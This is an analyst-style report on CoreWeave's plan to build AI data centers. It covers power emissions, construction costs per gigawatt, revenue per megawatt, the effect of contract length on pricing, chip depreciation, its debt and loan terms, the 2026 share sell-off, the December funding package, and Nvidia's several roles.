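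Coal power emits more than gas, at about 820 kilograms per megawatt-hour. Indonesia, where CoreWeave has contracted 360 MW, gets most of its electricity from coal. If that site ran at 80% of capacity entirely on coal power, it would add about 2 million tonnes a year. CoreWeave's sites in Norway would add very little, because almost all electricity there comes from hydroelectric dams.

CoreWeave has not published enough information to show where it falls within this range. Computing's *AI-native clouds are built on borrowed time and money* calls this gap a "red flag". In its annual report, CoreWeave said it was still measuring the emissions from its facilities and the electricity it buys.

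The effect of any clean power contracts would depend on whether they led to new generation. If CoreWeave pays for a wind farm that nobody would otherwise have built, it adds clean electricity to the grid. If it buys the output of an existing nuclear plant, its reported emissions will be lower, but the plant's former customers may have to use electricity from gas plants instead.

Gas is also the faster option in many places. When CoreWeave went public, Axios (2025) reported that most data center operators cared more about getting power quickly than about whether it was carbon-free. CoreWeave plans to build 5 gigawatts by 2030, and a site that waits for a new wind farm or reactor could miss that deadline.

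## What would 5 gigawatts cost, and can customer contracts pay for it?

Building 5 GW of AI data centers would cost about $250 billion at the price Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave in October 2026. CoreWeave would spend roughly two-thirds of that on computers and pay for most of the rest through rent. At the end of September it had signed contracts for $132.5 billion of future revenue, but its sites were earning only about $9 million per megawatt a year, too little to pay for new sites at Huang's price within a five-year contract. CoreWeave therefore needs higher prices on its new contracts, or chips that still bring in good revenue after the first contract ends.

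### The cost of a gigawatt

Huang estimated that a gigawatt would cost $50 billion, including the site, power, buildings, equipment, storage and cooling, according to EconoTimes' *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks* (2026). At that price, 5 GW would cost $250 billion, and Nvidia's $2 billion investment in January would cover 0.8% of it, or 40 MW.

CoreWeave's full 8 GW would cost $400 billion, but some of that money is already spent. If the company ends 2026 with 1.85 GW running, the remaining 6.15 GW would cost about $308 billion.

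| Estimate | Cost per GW | 5 GW | 8 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| IREN's site for Microsoft | $43–45 billion | $215–225 billion | $344–360 billion |
| Bank of America, data centers in general | $49 billion | $245 billion | $392 billion |
| Huang, October 2026 | $50 billion | $250 billion | $400 billion |
| Bank of America, AI-focused sites | $57 billion | $285 billion | $456 billion |

The other estimates come from *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article that compares Huang's figure with company filings. These estimates differ more than they appear to, because Huang's gigawatt is the power of the whole facility, while IREN's cost is for each megawatt that reaches the computers. IREN needs about 1.6 MW of total power for each of those megawatts, so its cost is only $27–28 billion per gigawatt of total power.

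In September, Huang said that a 1 GW data center contains about $60 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to Traderzeitung's *NVIDIA* (2026). At that rate, the Nvidia hardware alone for 5 GW would cost $300 billion, which is hard to reconcile with his own total of $250 billion. He may have had a later generation of chips in mind, but $250 billion is still a rough estimate and could easily be too low for sites that open near 2030.

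IREN's site provides the clearest split between server and data center costs. IREN is spending $5.8 billion on Dell servers for 200 MW of computing, or $29 million per megawatt. The data center costs another $14–16 million per megawatt. The server price includes parts other than GPUs, and the data center price includes electrical and cooling equipment.

The same proportions would split Huang's $250 billion into about $165 billion for servers and $85 billion for everything else. Electricity is a running cost, and a fairly small one. At $80 per megawatt-hour, close to the average price for American industrial users, 35 TWh would cost $2.8 billion a year.

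### What the landlords pay

CoreWeave doesn't have to raise the whole $50 billion per gigawatt itself, because developers pay for the buildings it leases. But its rent has to cover the interest on their loans.

That interest can be expensive. *What Is the Point of the Neoclouds?* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that one landlord building for CoreWeave borrowed at 9.875%. If a developer borrowed the full $17 million per megawatt implied by Huang's total, it would pay about $1.7 million a year in interest at that rate for each megawatt, three times the cost of the electricity.

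### Spending in 2026

CoreWeave expects capital expenditure of $37–39 billion in 2026, nearly three times its forecast revenue, while adding about 1 GW of active power. That is about $38 million per megawatt, even though landlords own nearly all the buildings.

The 2026 spending per megawatt looks high partly because servers go into service after the power is available. CoreWeave added 260 MW in the last quarter of 2025 but put many of the servers there into service in 2026. The 2026 spending also includes servers held up by delays at the Denton site. Dividing that spending by the 1.1 GW that CoreWeave added between September 2025 and September 2026 lowers the figure to about $34 million per megawatt.

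The mismatch was much larger in the third quarter of 2026. CoreWeave reported $14.5 billion of capital expenditure but added only about 200 MW, or $72 million per megawatt, because it was still filling sites that had received power in June. Its cash spending on equipment was $9.4 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub. Reported capital expenditure was higher because it includes equipment when the equipment enters service, not when CoreWeave pays the supplier.

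CoreWeave's accounts provide a check on these figures. In August, the company had $46.7 billion of property and equipment on its balance sheet, mostly GPUs (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). With 1.5 GW running in June, that is about $31 million per megawatt. This figure excludes the landlords' buildings and the value older chips have already lost.

If CoreWeave keeps spending $38 million per megawatt, going from 1.85 GW to a total of 5 GW would cost about $120 billion, or $30 billion a year from 2027 through 2030. That is less than it spent in 2026. Reaching 8 GW would cost about $234 billion, or $58 billion a year, which is about 50% more than it spent in 2026.

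### Revenue per megawatt

CoreWeave's revenue was $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $14.6 billion annualized. Its active power averaged about 1.6 GW during the quarter, so annualized revenue was about $9 million per megawatt.

| Quarter | Revenue | Average active power | Revenue per MW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.36 billion | 0.53 GW | $10.3 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.58 billion | 1.25 GW | $8.2 million |
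| Third quarter of 2026 | $3.66 billion | 1.6 GW | $9.2 million |

Each average is the midpoint between the figures for the start and end of the quarter. CoreWeave earned less per megawatt than a year earlier despite its price increases, most likely because much of its new power was not yet running computers. Revenue per *working* megawatt must be higher than $9 million, but CoreWeave doesn't publish the figures needed to calculate it.

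The large cloud companies earn about twice as much per megawatt as CoreWeave. HSBC estimated in October that they take in $17–18 million per megawatt a year, and attributed the gap to their shorter contracts, wider range of cloud services and many smaller customers. CoreWeave mostly rents out large blocks of computing for years at a time, at closer to wholesale prices.

### High prices or long commitments

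In September, CoreWeave reported that customers who signed three- to six-month contracts in the third quarter were paying much more, about $40 million per megawatt a year, according to Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Is Charging More for AI Compute, and Customers Keep Paying*. Huang used the same rate in October when he said a gigawatt that cost $50 billion to build could generate $40 billion of revenue a year. At that rate, revenue would equal the construction cost in 15 months.

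But a customer who signs for six months has promised only half of one year's payment. The table shows the total each customer has committed to pay, based on prices that Cape Fear Advisors collected or calculated.

| Contract | Length | Price per MW a year | Total commitment per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's short contracts | 3–6 months | about $40 million | $10–20 million |
| IREN's recent contracts | 3 years | over $20 million | over $60 million |
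| Nvidia with IREN | 5 years | $18–19 million | $91–94 million |
| Nscale's average | 5 years or more | $13 million | at least $67 million |
| Microsoft with IREN | 5 years | $10 million | $48 million |

The short contracts have the highest price and the smallest commitment. If CoreWeave filled a new site with them, recovering up to 80% of Huang's $50 million per megawatt would depend on customers it hadn't found yet, at unknown prices. A long contract protects CoreWeave if prices fall but prevents it from charging more if they rise.

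The companies signed these contracts at different times and for different chips, so contract length doesn't explain all the differences in price. Microsoft gets a low price from IREN partly because lenders trust Microsoft to pay, so IREN can borrow at about 7% instead of the 9% it pays for customers without an investment-grade rating. The power figures also aren't fully comparable, because CoreWeave hasn't said whether its $40 million is for each megawatt of computing power or of total site power. If it means computing power, the price is about $25 million per megawatt of total power, using IREN's ratio of total to computing power.

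CoreWeave's short contracts seem to be a small part of its business. Its contracts averaged five years at the end of 2025, and it earns far less than $40 million per megawatt overall. CoreWeave said short contracts helped its profit margin in the third quarter, but it has not said how much revenue they brought in.

Short contracts are most useful for chips that CoreWeave has already paid for, or for a site that is ready a few months before its long-term customer needs it. They are a weak basis for financing new sites, because lenders want revenue that lasts as long as the loan.

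### Would a new site pay for itself in five years?

Suppose CoreWeave leases a new site, fills it at Huang's prices and earns its current average of $9.2 million per megawatt a year. A rough five-year account for each megawatt looks like this:

| Item | Five-year total per MW |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $46 million |
| Servers | $33 million |
| Rent, counting only the landlord's interest at 9.875% | $8 million |
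| Electricity | $3 million |
| Left for everything else | $2 million |

"Everything else" includes staff, repairs, the rest of the rent and the interest on CoreWeave's own loans. At the company's average borrowing cost of 7.9%, interest on the servers alone would be about $7 million, so the site would lose money.

CoreWeave would have to charge more than $10 million per megawatt a year to cover the listed costs and that interest. Nscale's average of about $13 million would leave some room for profit, and the price Nvidia pays IREN would leave plenty. The 5 GW could therefore cover these costs at the higher prices in recent long-term contracts, but not at CoreWeave's current average.

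The comparison is a little unfair to CoreWeave, since many of its existing contracts are for cheaper hardware and some of its powered sites were still filling up. But its actual results support the same conclusion. In the third quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of $207 million, or about 6% of revenue, but lost $709 million after interest and other items. Amazon's cloud business had an operating margin of 39% in the second quarter.

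Customers can also help by paying early. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results, according to Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. More than $3 billion of that was for equipment already running. Wheatley (2026) reported in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* that Intrator expects prepayments and hardware partners to supply most of the money the company needs in 2027. Prepayments reduce how much CoreWeave has to borrow, but apart from saving interest they don't make a site more profitable, because CoreWeave still has to provide the computing later without being paid for it again.

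### The $132.5 billion backlog

CoreWeave's backlog is the revenue it expects from signed contracts but has not yet earned. It grew from $55.6 billion in September 2025 to $104 billion in June 2026 and $132.5 billion in September 2026. CoreWeave also earned $3.66 billion in that last quarter, so it must have added about $32 billion of business in three months.

Most of CoreWeave's backlog, more than $50 billion, met the strict accounting definition of "remaining performance obligations" in the third quarter of 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *CoreWeave, Inc. Q3 FY2025 Earnings Call*. That definition covers revenue from signed contracts for services a company has yet to deliver. The backlog also includes other amounts CoreWeave expects to earn under committed contracts.

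CoreWeave receives most of the money in its contract backlog only after it delivers working computers, and it has to pay for servers, rent, electricity and interest out of that money. Much of the backlog is for sites that CoreWeave has not yet switched on.

If customers paid the $132.5 billion backlog evenly over five years, it would fill about 2.9 GW at CoreWeave's present average price, or 2 GW at $13 million per megawatt a year. Either amount is more than CoreWeave had running in September, so it has buyers for much of what it will open next. But to fill all 8 GW, it would still need to sell at least 5 GW more and find new customers for any sites whose contracts end before 2030.

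### How concentrated are the customers?

CoreWeave's best-known customers are Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. Microsoft supplied about 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. In September 2025, Meta signed a contract worth up to $14.2 billion and OpenAI signed one worth up to $6.5 billion, according to Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue*. OpenAI had also signed earlier contracts.

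CoreWeave has since stopped naming the customers behind each share of its revenue. Its first two quarterly reports of 2026 identify large customers only by letter, and the letters may change from one report to the next, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The largest customer accounted for 45% of revenue in the first quarter. In the second quarter, the largest accounted for 36% and another for 26%, a combined 62%. Microsoft is probably one of those two, but the filings don't confirm it.

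The largest customer's share of revenue fell because CoreWeave's total revenue more than doubled. That customer paid CoreWeave at least $1.8 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with about $1.6 billion from the largest customer a year earlier.

The backlog also became less dependent on a single customer during 2025. In November, Agrawal said no customer made up more than about 35% of it, down from about 85% at the start of the year, according to Fierce Network's *CoreWeave preps for monster capex growth in 2026*. The backlog has more than doubled since then, so each customer's share may have changed considerably.

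CoreWeave's large customers pose different risks. Microsoft can almost certainly pay, but it competes with CoreWeave and may not renew its contracts once it has enough data centers of its own. It spent $115.9 billion on capital projects in its 2026 fiscal year. AI labs have fewer data centers of their own, but their ability to pay depends more on how fast they grow and how much they raise from investors.

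Intrator answers that CoreWeave can move equipment from one customer to another because it builds to a standard that suits both training and inference. That works if the problem is limited to one customer. But if a large AI lab stopped paying because demand for AI had weakened, CoreWeave would have to find a replacement while other customers were also cutting back.

### How long do the chips keep earning?

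CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years, which comes to $5.5 million a year for the $33 million of servers in each new megawatt. If the servers were worth using for only four years, the annual cost would rise to $8.3 million, an increase equal to 30% of CoreWeave's current revenue per megawatt.

A typical first contract ends after five years, a year before the servers are fully written off on CoreWeave's own schedule. The company needs a second contract to cover the remaining cost.

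Skeptics expect older chips to lose value quickly because new ones do much more work with the same electricity, about three times as much in Cognition's best result on Vera Rubin. If customers can rent either, owners of older chips have to charge much less. And when electricity is scarce, an old chip uses power that could do more work in a new one.

But replacing a working rack means spending another $30 million or more per megawatt. CoreWeave's existing servers are worth running as long as customers pay more than it costs to keep them on. Suppose the price halves after five years, to $4.6 million per megawatt a year. After $1.7 million of rent and $0.6 million for electricity, CoreWeave would have about $2.3 million left to pay for staff and repairs. It would keep the servers running, but they would earn far less than the $5.5 million it still had to write off for the sixth year.

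Cape Fear Advisors describes the same limits from the customer's side. A company that could build its own data center won't pay CoreWeave more than the cost of building one, plus a premium for speed and for avoiding the risk of ownership. CoreWeave's credit agreements restrict it from selling the servers, so it has little choice but to rent them out again. A second contract could therefore be worth anything from slightly more than the running costs to nearly the price of new computing.

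Rental prices in 2026 have been much higher than the skeptics expected. CoreWeave said its Ampere and Hopper chips, the two generations before Blackwell, rented for 30% to 50% more in the third quarter than in the second. It also renewed a contract for A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, for three years at a price it would usually get on a one-year contract. The renewal is good evidence that six-year-old designs can still do useful work, and that at least one customer expects to need them until about 2029.

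The next, larger test comes when contracts expire on more than 130,000 GPUs in 2027 and about 170,000 more in 2028. Intrator gave these figures in November and said customers were already competing for the GPUs. The title of 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For* (2026) is stronger than his statement, which described interested customers rather than signed renewals.

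The first group would use about 190 MW at the average power per GPU that CoreWeave reported for 2024. That is a tenth of the active power the company expects at the end of 2026. High prices in 2027 would help CoreWeave's profits but pay for only a small part of the 5 GW.

All of this evidence comes from a shortage, when customers who can't get Blackwell or Rubin chips will pay more for older ones. CoreWeave also chose which prices to report, and it doesn't publish a full list of renewals with their lengths and original prices. The price increases therefore don't show what an old chip will earn once new ones are easy to get.

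That could matter most around 2031, when five-year contracts for the hardware CoreWeave installed in 2026 start to expire. By then, CoreWeave and its competitors plan to have opened many more gigawatts of data centers, most of them filled with newer chips. If they succeed, CoreWeave will be looking for second customers for a far larger number of old GPUs, and those customers will have much more computing capacity to choose from.

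## Who lends CoreWeave the money, and on what terms?

CoreWeave borrows from banks, insurers, bond investors and suppliers, and it owed them $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026. Its cheapest loans rely on contracts with customers such as Meta, and those it arranged in 2026 cost 2.25 to 5.5 percentage points more than a benchmark rate. Investors were much warier of its unsecured bonds. Some yielded more than 16% that autumn, so CoreWeave said it would stop selling them at such rates. In December it announced more than $9.5 billion of other funding and said it had financed its existing contracts through 2027. That statement covers only the parent company's share of the cost and excludes the capacity CoreWeave has yet to sign for 2030.

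### How a delayed-draw term loan works

CoreWeave uses delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs), which the borrower takes in stages, to buy servers for particular customers. One example is its $8.5 billion loan of March 2026, for a contract with Meta.

Meta first signed a contract to pay for several years of computing. CoreWeave then borrowed the money through a separate subsidiary. The subsidiary can draw the loan in stages until June 2027 and must repay all of it by March 2032, according to CoreWeave (2026). It pays interest on what it has drawn and a fee of 0.5% a year on the rest. Drawing the loan in stages suits CoreWeave because its buildings and servers arrive over many months.

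The subsidiary spends each draw on servers and related equipment. A loan rarely covers the full cost, so the parent company has to provide the rest. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared seven of CoreWeave's loan agreements and found that lenders financed between 60% and 90% of the equipment.

Once the computers are running, the customer's payments go into an account set up for that deal. Lenders receive interest and repayments from it first, and the parent company can take what is left. If the payments stop, the lenders have a claim on the subsidiary's assets, including the servers.

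As a safety margin, lenders also require a minimum debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash a deal brings in divided by the interest and repayments due over the same period. The March loan requires a ratio of at least 1.15, or $115 of cash for every $100 due. A $3.1 billion loan in May, which involved customers with weaker credit, set the minimum at 1.35, according to CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

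Morgan Stanley and the Japanese bank MUFG arranged the March loan. CoreWeave said Blackstone's credit and insurance business was the anchor investor and that other banks, asset managers and insurers joined it. The May loan was the first of its kind that CoreWeave sold widely enough for investors to trade it afterward, which gave the company access to more lenders.

### The four loans of 2026

Lenders set the interest rate on these loans at a margin above the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR), a benchmark that tracks the cost of borrowing overnight against US government debt. They quote the margin in *basis points*, or hundredths of a percentage point, so 225 basis points is 2.25 percentage points. On $1 billion of debt, each extra percentage point costs $10 million a year.

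All three big rating agencies rate CoreWeave itself as "junk", meaning below the lowest investment-grade rating, which is Baa3 at Moody's and BBB- at Fitch. The March loan's A3 rating is three steps above Baa3 because the agencies were mainly judging a deal that Meta pays for.

If a deal fails, lenders with *recourse* can claim against the parent company as well as the assets of the deal. CoreWeave guaranteed repayment of the March loan only in the case of specified "bad acts", a term that usually covers misconduct such as fraud. It guaranteed the May loan in full.

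| Loan | Customers | Margin over SOFR | Rating | Full parent guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, $8.5 billion | Meta | 2.25 points | A3 / A (low) | No |
| May, $3.1 billion | Two companies without investment-grade ratings | 4.50 points | Ba2 / BB+ | Yes |
| August, $2.6 billion | AI, finance and technology companies | 5.50 points | Ba2 / BB+ | Yes |
| December, $4.3 billion | Meta | 3.00 points | A- expected from Fitch | No |

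The banks were still marketing the December loan at the end of November, with a proposed margin of 3.25 points, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026). EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Sets Terms on $4.3 Billion GPU-Backed Loan as Stock Slips* (2026) reported that investors then placed orders for more than $8 billion. The final margin was 3 points. Investors paid 98.75 cents for each dollar of the loan, so CoreWeave will receive about $54 million less than it has to repay.

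**The customer's credit** probably explains most of the difference between the March and May loans. Lenders charged twice the margin in May even though CoreWeave guaranteed that loan in full, so they evidently valued a contract with Meta more than CoreWeave's own promise to pay. The terms of a 2024 loan also depended on the customer's credit. Its lenders financed 90% of the equipment for customers with investment-grade ratings. For the others, they financed only 60% and charged 13 percentage points over SOFR.

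**The length of the contracts** is the most obvious difference between the May and August loans, which have the same ratings and the same guarantee. In the earlier loans, customers' contracts lasted at least as long as the debt. The August loan runs for about five years, but its contracts average about three, according to CoreWeave (2026). Lenders are therefore relying on customers to renew, or on CoreWeave to find new ones.

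Shorter contracts don't explain all of the extra point in August, because CoreWeave's borrowing costs were rising anyway. The margin rose by 0.75 points in the nine months between the March and December loans, even though Meta's credit supported both and CoreWeave fully guaranteed neither. The customers in August were also different. Bloomberg reported that they were the AI lab Anthropic and the trading firms Jane Street and Hudson River Trading, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026).

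### What happens after the third year?

CoreWeave presented the August loan as a breakthrough because shorter contracts often bring higher prices. The extra interest is small by comparison. If a loan covers 70% of the $33 million of servers in a new megawatt, one more percentage point of interest costs about $230,000 a year. IREN's recent three-year contracts pay at least $7 million more per megawatt than Nscale's longer ones.

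The larger risk is that CoreWeave will still owe money on the chips when the contracts end. If it repaid the $2.6 billion in equal monthly amounts from February 2027, when repayments begin, to August 2031, it would still owe about $1.1 billion in August 2029, three years after the loan closed. This is a rough estimate, because the actual repayment schedule is not public and contracts that start later will end later.

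CoreWeave can renew the contracts or rent the computers to someone else, within limits set by the loan agreement. If it can do neither at a high enough price, the parent company has to cover the shortfall, because it guaranteed the debt.

CoreWeave also cannot count on smaller repayments if a customer renegotiates. The four newer loans that Cape Fear Advisors examined follow percentage schedules fixed at signing. A clause added to one of the older loans in September 2025 keeps certain repayments at their original level even if the customer's contract shrinks, unless the lenders agree otherwise.

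### Bonds and other debt of the parent company

The parent company has to raise whatever the loans for individual deals don't cover, and in 2026 it raised most of that money through unsecured debt. Buyers of unsecured bonds have no claim on particular servers or contracts, so they usually want a higher return.

In April, CoreWeave sold bonds that pay 9.75% a year until 2031. In June it sold €2 billion of bonds at 8.5% and $1.25 billion at 9.625%, all due in 2032, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on €2 Billion Euro Notes and $1.25 Billion Notes* (2026). It had not sold bonds in euros before. It also raised $4.2 billion in the third quarter from convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares if the share price rises far enough.

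CoreWeave often raised money within days of signing a customer. In April, for example, it announced a further $21 billion contract with Meta and several kinds of new debt in the same week. Fortune (2026) described the financing of this growth as being as aggressive as the engineering.

CoreWeave's debt rose by a net $25.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The parent company's bonds and convertible notes accounted for $14.5 billion of that, or 56%, and the subsidiaries that hold individual deals accounted for only $8.0 billion. Most of the remaining $3.4 billion was supplier credit and a revolving bank loan.

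### The position at the end of September 2026

| Type of debt | Amount owed |
|---|---|
| Delayed-draw term loans | $17.6 billion |
| Credit from suppliers, with recourse to the parent | $6.9 billion |
| Revolving bank loan | $1.2 billion |
| Bonds, convertible notes and other debt | about $21 billion |
| **Total** | **$46.9 billion** |

According to *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), only $5.3 billion of the total was non-recourse. The other $41.6 billion, or 89%, was recourse debt. Even on the delayed-draw loans, lenders can pursue the parent for roughly 70% of what they are owed. Borrowing through subsidiaries gives lenders first claim on each deal's cash, but so far it gives the rest of CoreWeave little protection if a deal goes wrong.

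The March and May loans also include "cross-default" clauses, under which a default on certain other debts counts as a default on the loan.

The average cost of CoreWeave's debt was 7.9%, down 2.5 points in a year, according to Eastmoney's *CoreWeave高管在电话会上表示 截至第三财季末 公司全业务的加权平均债务成本为7.9%* (2026). It fell because CoreWeave has been replacing older, more expensive loans with much larger amounts of cheaper debt. That average covers only existing debt, however, and by the autumn new unsecured debt would have cost far more.

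Interest has grown almost exactly in step with sales:

| Quarter | Revenue | Net interest expense | Interest as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.21 billion | $267 million | 22% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.36 billion | $310 million | 23% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $2.58 billion | $640 million | 25% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $3.66 billion | $846 million | 23% |

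The second-quarter interest figures come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s Backlog Reaches About $104 Billion as Interest Expense Hits $640 Million* (2026). They give some support to both sides of the argument over CoreWeave's debt. Interest is not growing much faster than revenue, but it might have been expected to take a smaller share of revenue after sales nearly tripled in a year.

CoreWeave's operations don't yet earn enough to pay the interest on its debt. In the third quarter, its adjusted operating income, which leaves out share-based pay, was $379 million, less than half of the $846 million in interest. CoreWeave expected interest to rise to between $1.05 billion and $1.15 billion in the fourth quarter. The increase was largely unavoidable because the company had added about $12 billion of debt in the third quarter and had paid interest on much of it for only a few weeks.

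The principal CoreWeave has to repay in 2027 also rose, from $6.2 billion at the end of June to $11.0 billion three months later. Cape Fear Advisors estimated that 43% to 62% of the $11.0 billion was outside the delayed-draw loans, which would leave the parent company to repay between $4.7 billion and $6.8 billion.

### The sell-off of autumn 2026

CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in the month before it reported its third-quarter results on November 10. Wheatley reported that investors feared rising interest rates had made capital harder to get, and that they were selling shares in companies closely tied to the AI building boom. CFi.CN's *AI需求韧性凸显 CoreWeave三季报超预期债务忧虑缓和* (2026) attributed the drop to fear of an AI bubble and CoreWeave's heavy borrowing.

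CoreWeave was more exposed to these fears than most technology companies. It spends nearly three times its revenue on equipment each year, so waiting for markets to improve would slow its construction. Higher borrowing costs would also reduce its future profits, which gives investors another reason to sell.

Some of CoreWeave's bonds yielded more than 16%. A bond's yield rises when its price falls, because a new buyer pays less for the same interest and repayment. In late November, the 9.625% bonds due in 2032 traded below 75 cents on the dollar. A buyer at 75 cents who held the bond until CoreWeave repaid it in full would earn about 17% a year.

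CoreWeave would have to pay roughly these yields on new bonds, though the interest on bonds it had already sold did not change. If it borrowed at 16% instead of its average of 7.9%, five years' interest on the servers for a new megawatt would double to about $14 million. CoreWeave would have to charge customers roughly $1.4 million more per megawatt each year to cover the increase.

CoreWeave's third-quarter results lifted its shares sharply but helped its bonds less. Some analysts thought fears about financing had gone too far, since growing prepayments would reduce the company's need for outside capital. But two weeks after the report, the price of insurance against a CoreWeave default reached a record. By December 4 the shares had fallen to about $48, below the $87.20 that Nvidia paid in January.

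### Less unsecured debt, more money from customers

On the November earnings call, Agrawal said CoreWeave did not intend to issue more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 "at current yields". Under that statement, CoreWeave could still issue such debt if yields fell, or borrow in other ways. Dina reported that Agrawal expected less than $5 billion of new debt at the parent over the period.

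CoreWeave planned to rely instead on deal loans, customer prepayments, supplier credit and its own cash flow. It said deal loans could finance 70% to 100% of the equipment for a contract. This was a large change, because unsecured debt had supplied more than half of the increase in borrowing that year.

**Prepayments** have to grow quickly for the plan to work. They added $3.5 billion to CoreWeave's cash in the first nine months of 2026, far less than the roughly $9 billion of prepayments and deposits it expected in the three months after its November results. Customers paid something in advance on 70% of its 2026 deals, and in some cases paid for the entire contract.

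CoreWeave records an interest cost on prepayments and may have to return some of the money if a contract becomes cancellable. It also can't use the same part of a contract both to collect cash in advance and to support a loan.

### The December package

On December 7, CoreWeave announced that it had arranged more than $9.5 billion from four sources:

| Source | Amount | What CoreWeave gives in return |
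|---|---|---|
| Loan tied to Meta's contract | $4.35 billion | Interest and repayment by a subsidiary |
| Jane Street | $3 billion | Shares and warrants |
| Other share sales during the quarter | about $650 million | Shares at market prices |
| Prepayment from a new customer | more than $1.5 billion | Future computing |

Jane Street, the trading firm, agreed to buy 50 million units for $60 each. It will receive 7 million ordinary shares and 43 million "pre-funded" warrants, which it pays for almost in full up front and can exchange for shares later. Each unit also includes a warrant to buy another share for $95 until December 2031.

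CoreWeave pointed out that $60 was 25% above the shares' last closing price. But the $60 also pays for the second warrant, which is valuable because the shares could rise far above $95 in five years. Using a standard option model, Cape Fear Advisors estimated that the warrant was worth $18 to $32, depending on how much the share price is likely to move. That leaves $28 to $42 for the share itself, which is 13% to 42% less than the market price.

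The range is wide because nobody knows how volatile the shares will be, but the calculation is more informative than the headline premium. Jane Street would have paid more than the market price only if the shares were much less volatile than assumed in the model. Five calm years would be surprising, since CoreWeave had lost more than 40% of its market value in a single month that autumn.

The warrants cost CoreWeave no cash now, and if Jane Street uses all 50 million, CoreWeave will receive another $4.75 billion. Its shareholders bear the cost, since Jane Street will buy the shares at $95 only if they are worth more than that.

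CoreWeave had about 560 million shares on average in the third quarter, based on its loss per share. The deal will add about 9% to that number, or 18% if Jane Street exercises all the warrants. In September, CoreWeave spent $566 million on options to limit dilution from its convertible notes at share prices between about $98 and $200. Three months later, it sold warrants that could dilute shareholders at any price above $95.

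*Jane Street Pays a 25% Premium for $3 Billion of CoreWeave Stock* (Faisal, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's shares fell about 6% on the day of the announcement, to near $45, because investors worried about the number of new shares.

Jane Street has other reasons to support CoreWeave. In April it signed a $6 billion contract for computing and bought $1 billion of shares at $109 each (Stanciuc, 2026, *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027*). Those shares had lost more than half their value by December. Jane Street said it was investing again because it needs AI infrastructure. An investor that needs the data centers may accept terms that others would refuse, so its purchase is weaker evidence of the shares' value than a purchase by an investor with no other ties to the company.

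### Is the existing backlog funded through 2027?

CoreWeave said that with the December package it had secured the money it needed to deliver its existing backlog through 2027. TMTPost's *CoreWeave称已落实2027年底前积压订单所需融资* describes a narrower claim, covering only the money the parent company has to provide, so CoreWeave would still need loans for individual deals.

A rough calculation supports the narrower claim. To have about 3.1 GW running by the end of 2027, as Intrator expected in February, CoreWeave would need to add 1.25 GW that year. At its 2026 rate of $38 million per megawatt, that would cost about $47.5 billion. If deal loans covered 70%, the parent would have to supply the remaining $14 billion or so. CoreWeave expects more than $10.5 billion of prepayments and deposits, including the $9 billion it announced in November, and the December share sales bring in another $3.65 billion.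 The total is just over $14 billion.

But CoreWeave doesn't yet have all that money, and it will spend some of it in 2026. The parent also has to pay interest on its bonds and repay the $4.7 billion to $6.8 billion of debt that falls due outside the deal loans. To do so, it would need money from its operations, credit from suppliers or new borrowing.

The deal loans are a bigger uncertainty. In this example they would have to supply about $33 billion in 2027. At the end of September, CoreWeave had about $5 billion left to draw on its March and August loans, and the new Meta loan adds $4.3 billion. That leaves about $24 billion to arrange, more than the four 2026 loans combined ($18.5 billion). Suppliers' credit and larger prepayments would reduce the amount, but CoreWeave still depends on lenders being willing to finance its contracts.

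The strong demand for the Meta loan suggests that lenders are willing to fund CoreWeave when its customer has excellent credit. They may be less willing to lend against contracts with AI labs, whose ability to pay depends on the optimism about AI that weakened in the autumn. Investors readily bought the May and August loans, but they did so before the sell-off.

CoreWeave's claim also covers only the period through the end of 2027. To reach 8 GW, it would still have to open another 4.9 GW after that, most of which was not yet under contract in September. This would cost about $186 billion at the same rate. If deal loans covered 70%, the parent's share would be about $56 billion, almost six times the entire December package.

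CoreWeave has until 2030 to raise that money, and by then it should have far more revenue from operating sites. But it will have to start paying for the 2028 sites in 2027. The company said any further fundraising by the parent that year would mainly support growth, so it may well ask investors for more money before the end of the period it has described as funded.

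## What does Nvidia give and get, and is the financing circular?

Nvidia supplies CoreWeave's chips, owns part of the company, rents computing from it and has promised to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. The financing is partly circular, because money Nvidia puts into CoreWeave helps pay for Nvidia's chips. But the $2 billion Nvidia invested in January was only about 5% of CoreWeave's spending in 2026, and both companies probably earn most of their revenue from customers that Nvidia doesn't finance. In a downturn, Nvidia's guarantees to the industry could matter far more than the shares it owns, although neither company has disclosed a guarantee for a CoreWeave building.

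### Nvidia's roles

| Role | What Nvidia did | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Made all the GPUs in CoreWeave's fleet | As of the end of 2025 | Not published |
| Shareholder | Bought an early stake, then more shares | Before the 2025 listing, and in January 2026 | $2 billion in January |
| Customer | Rented back its own chips under "Project Osprey" | Before the 2025 listing | $1.3 billion |
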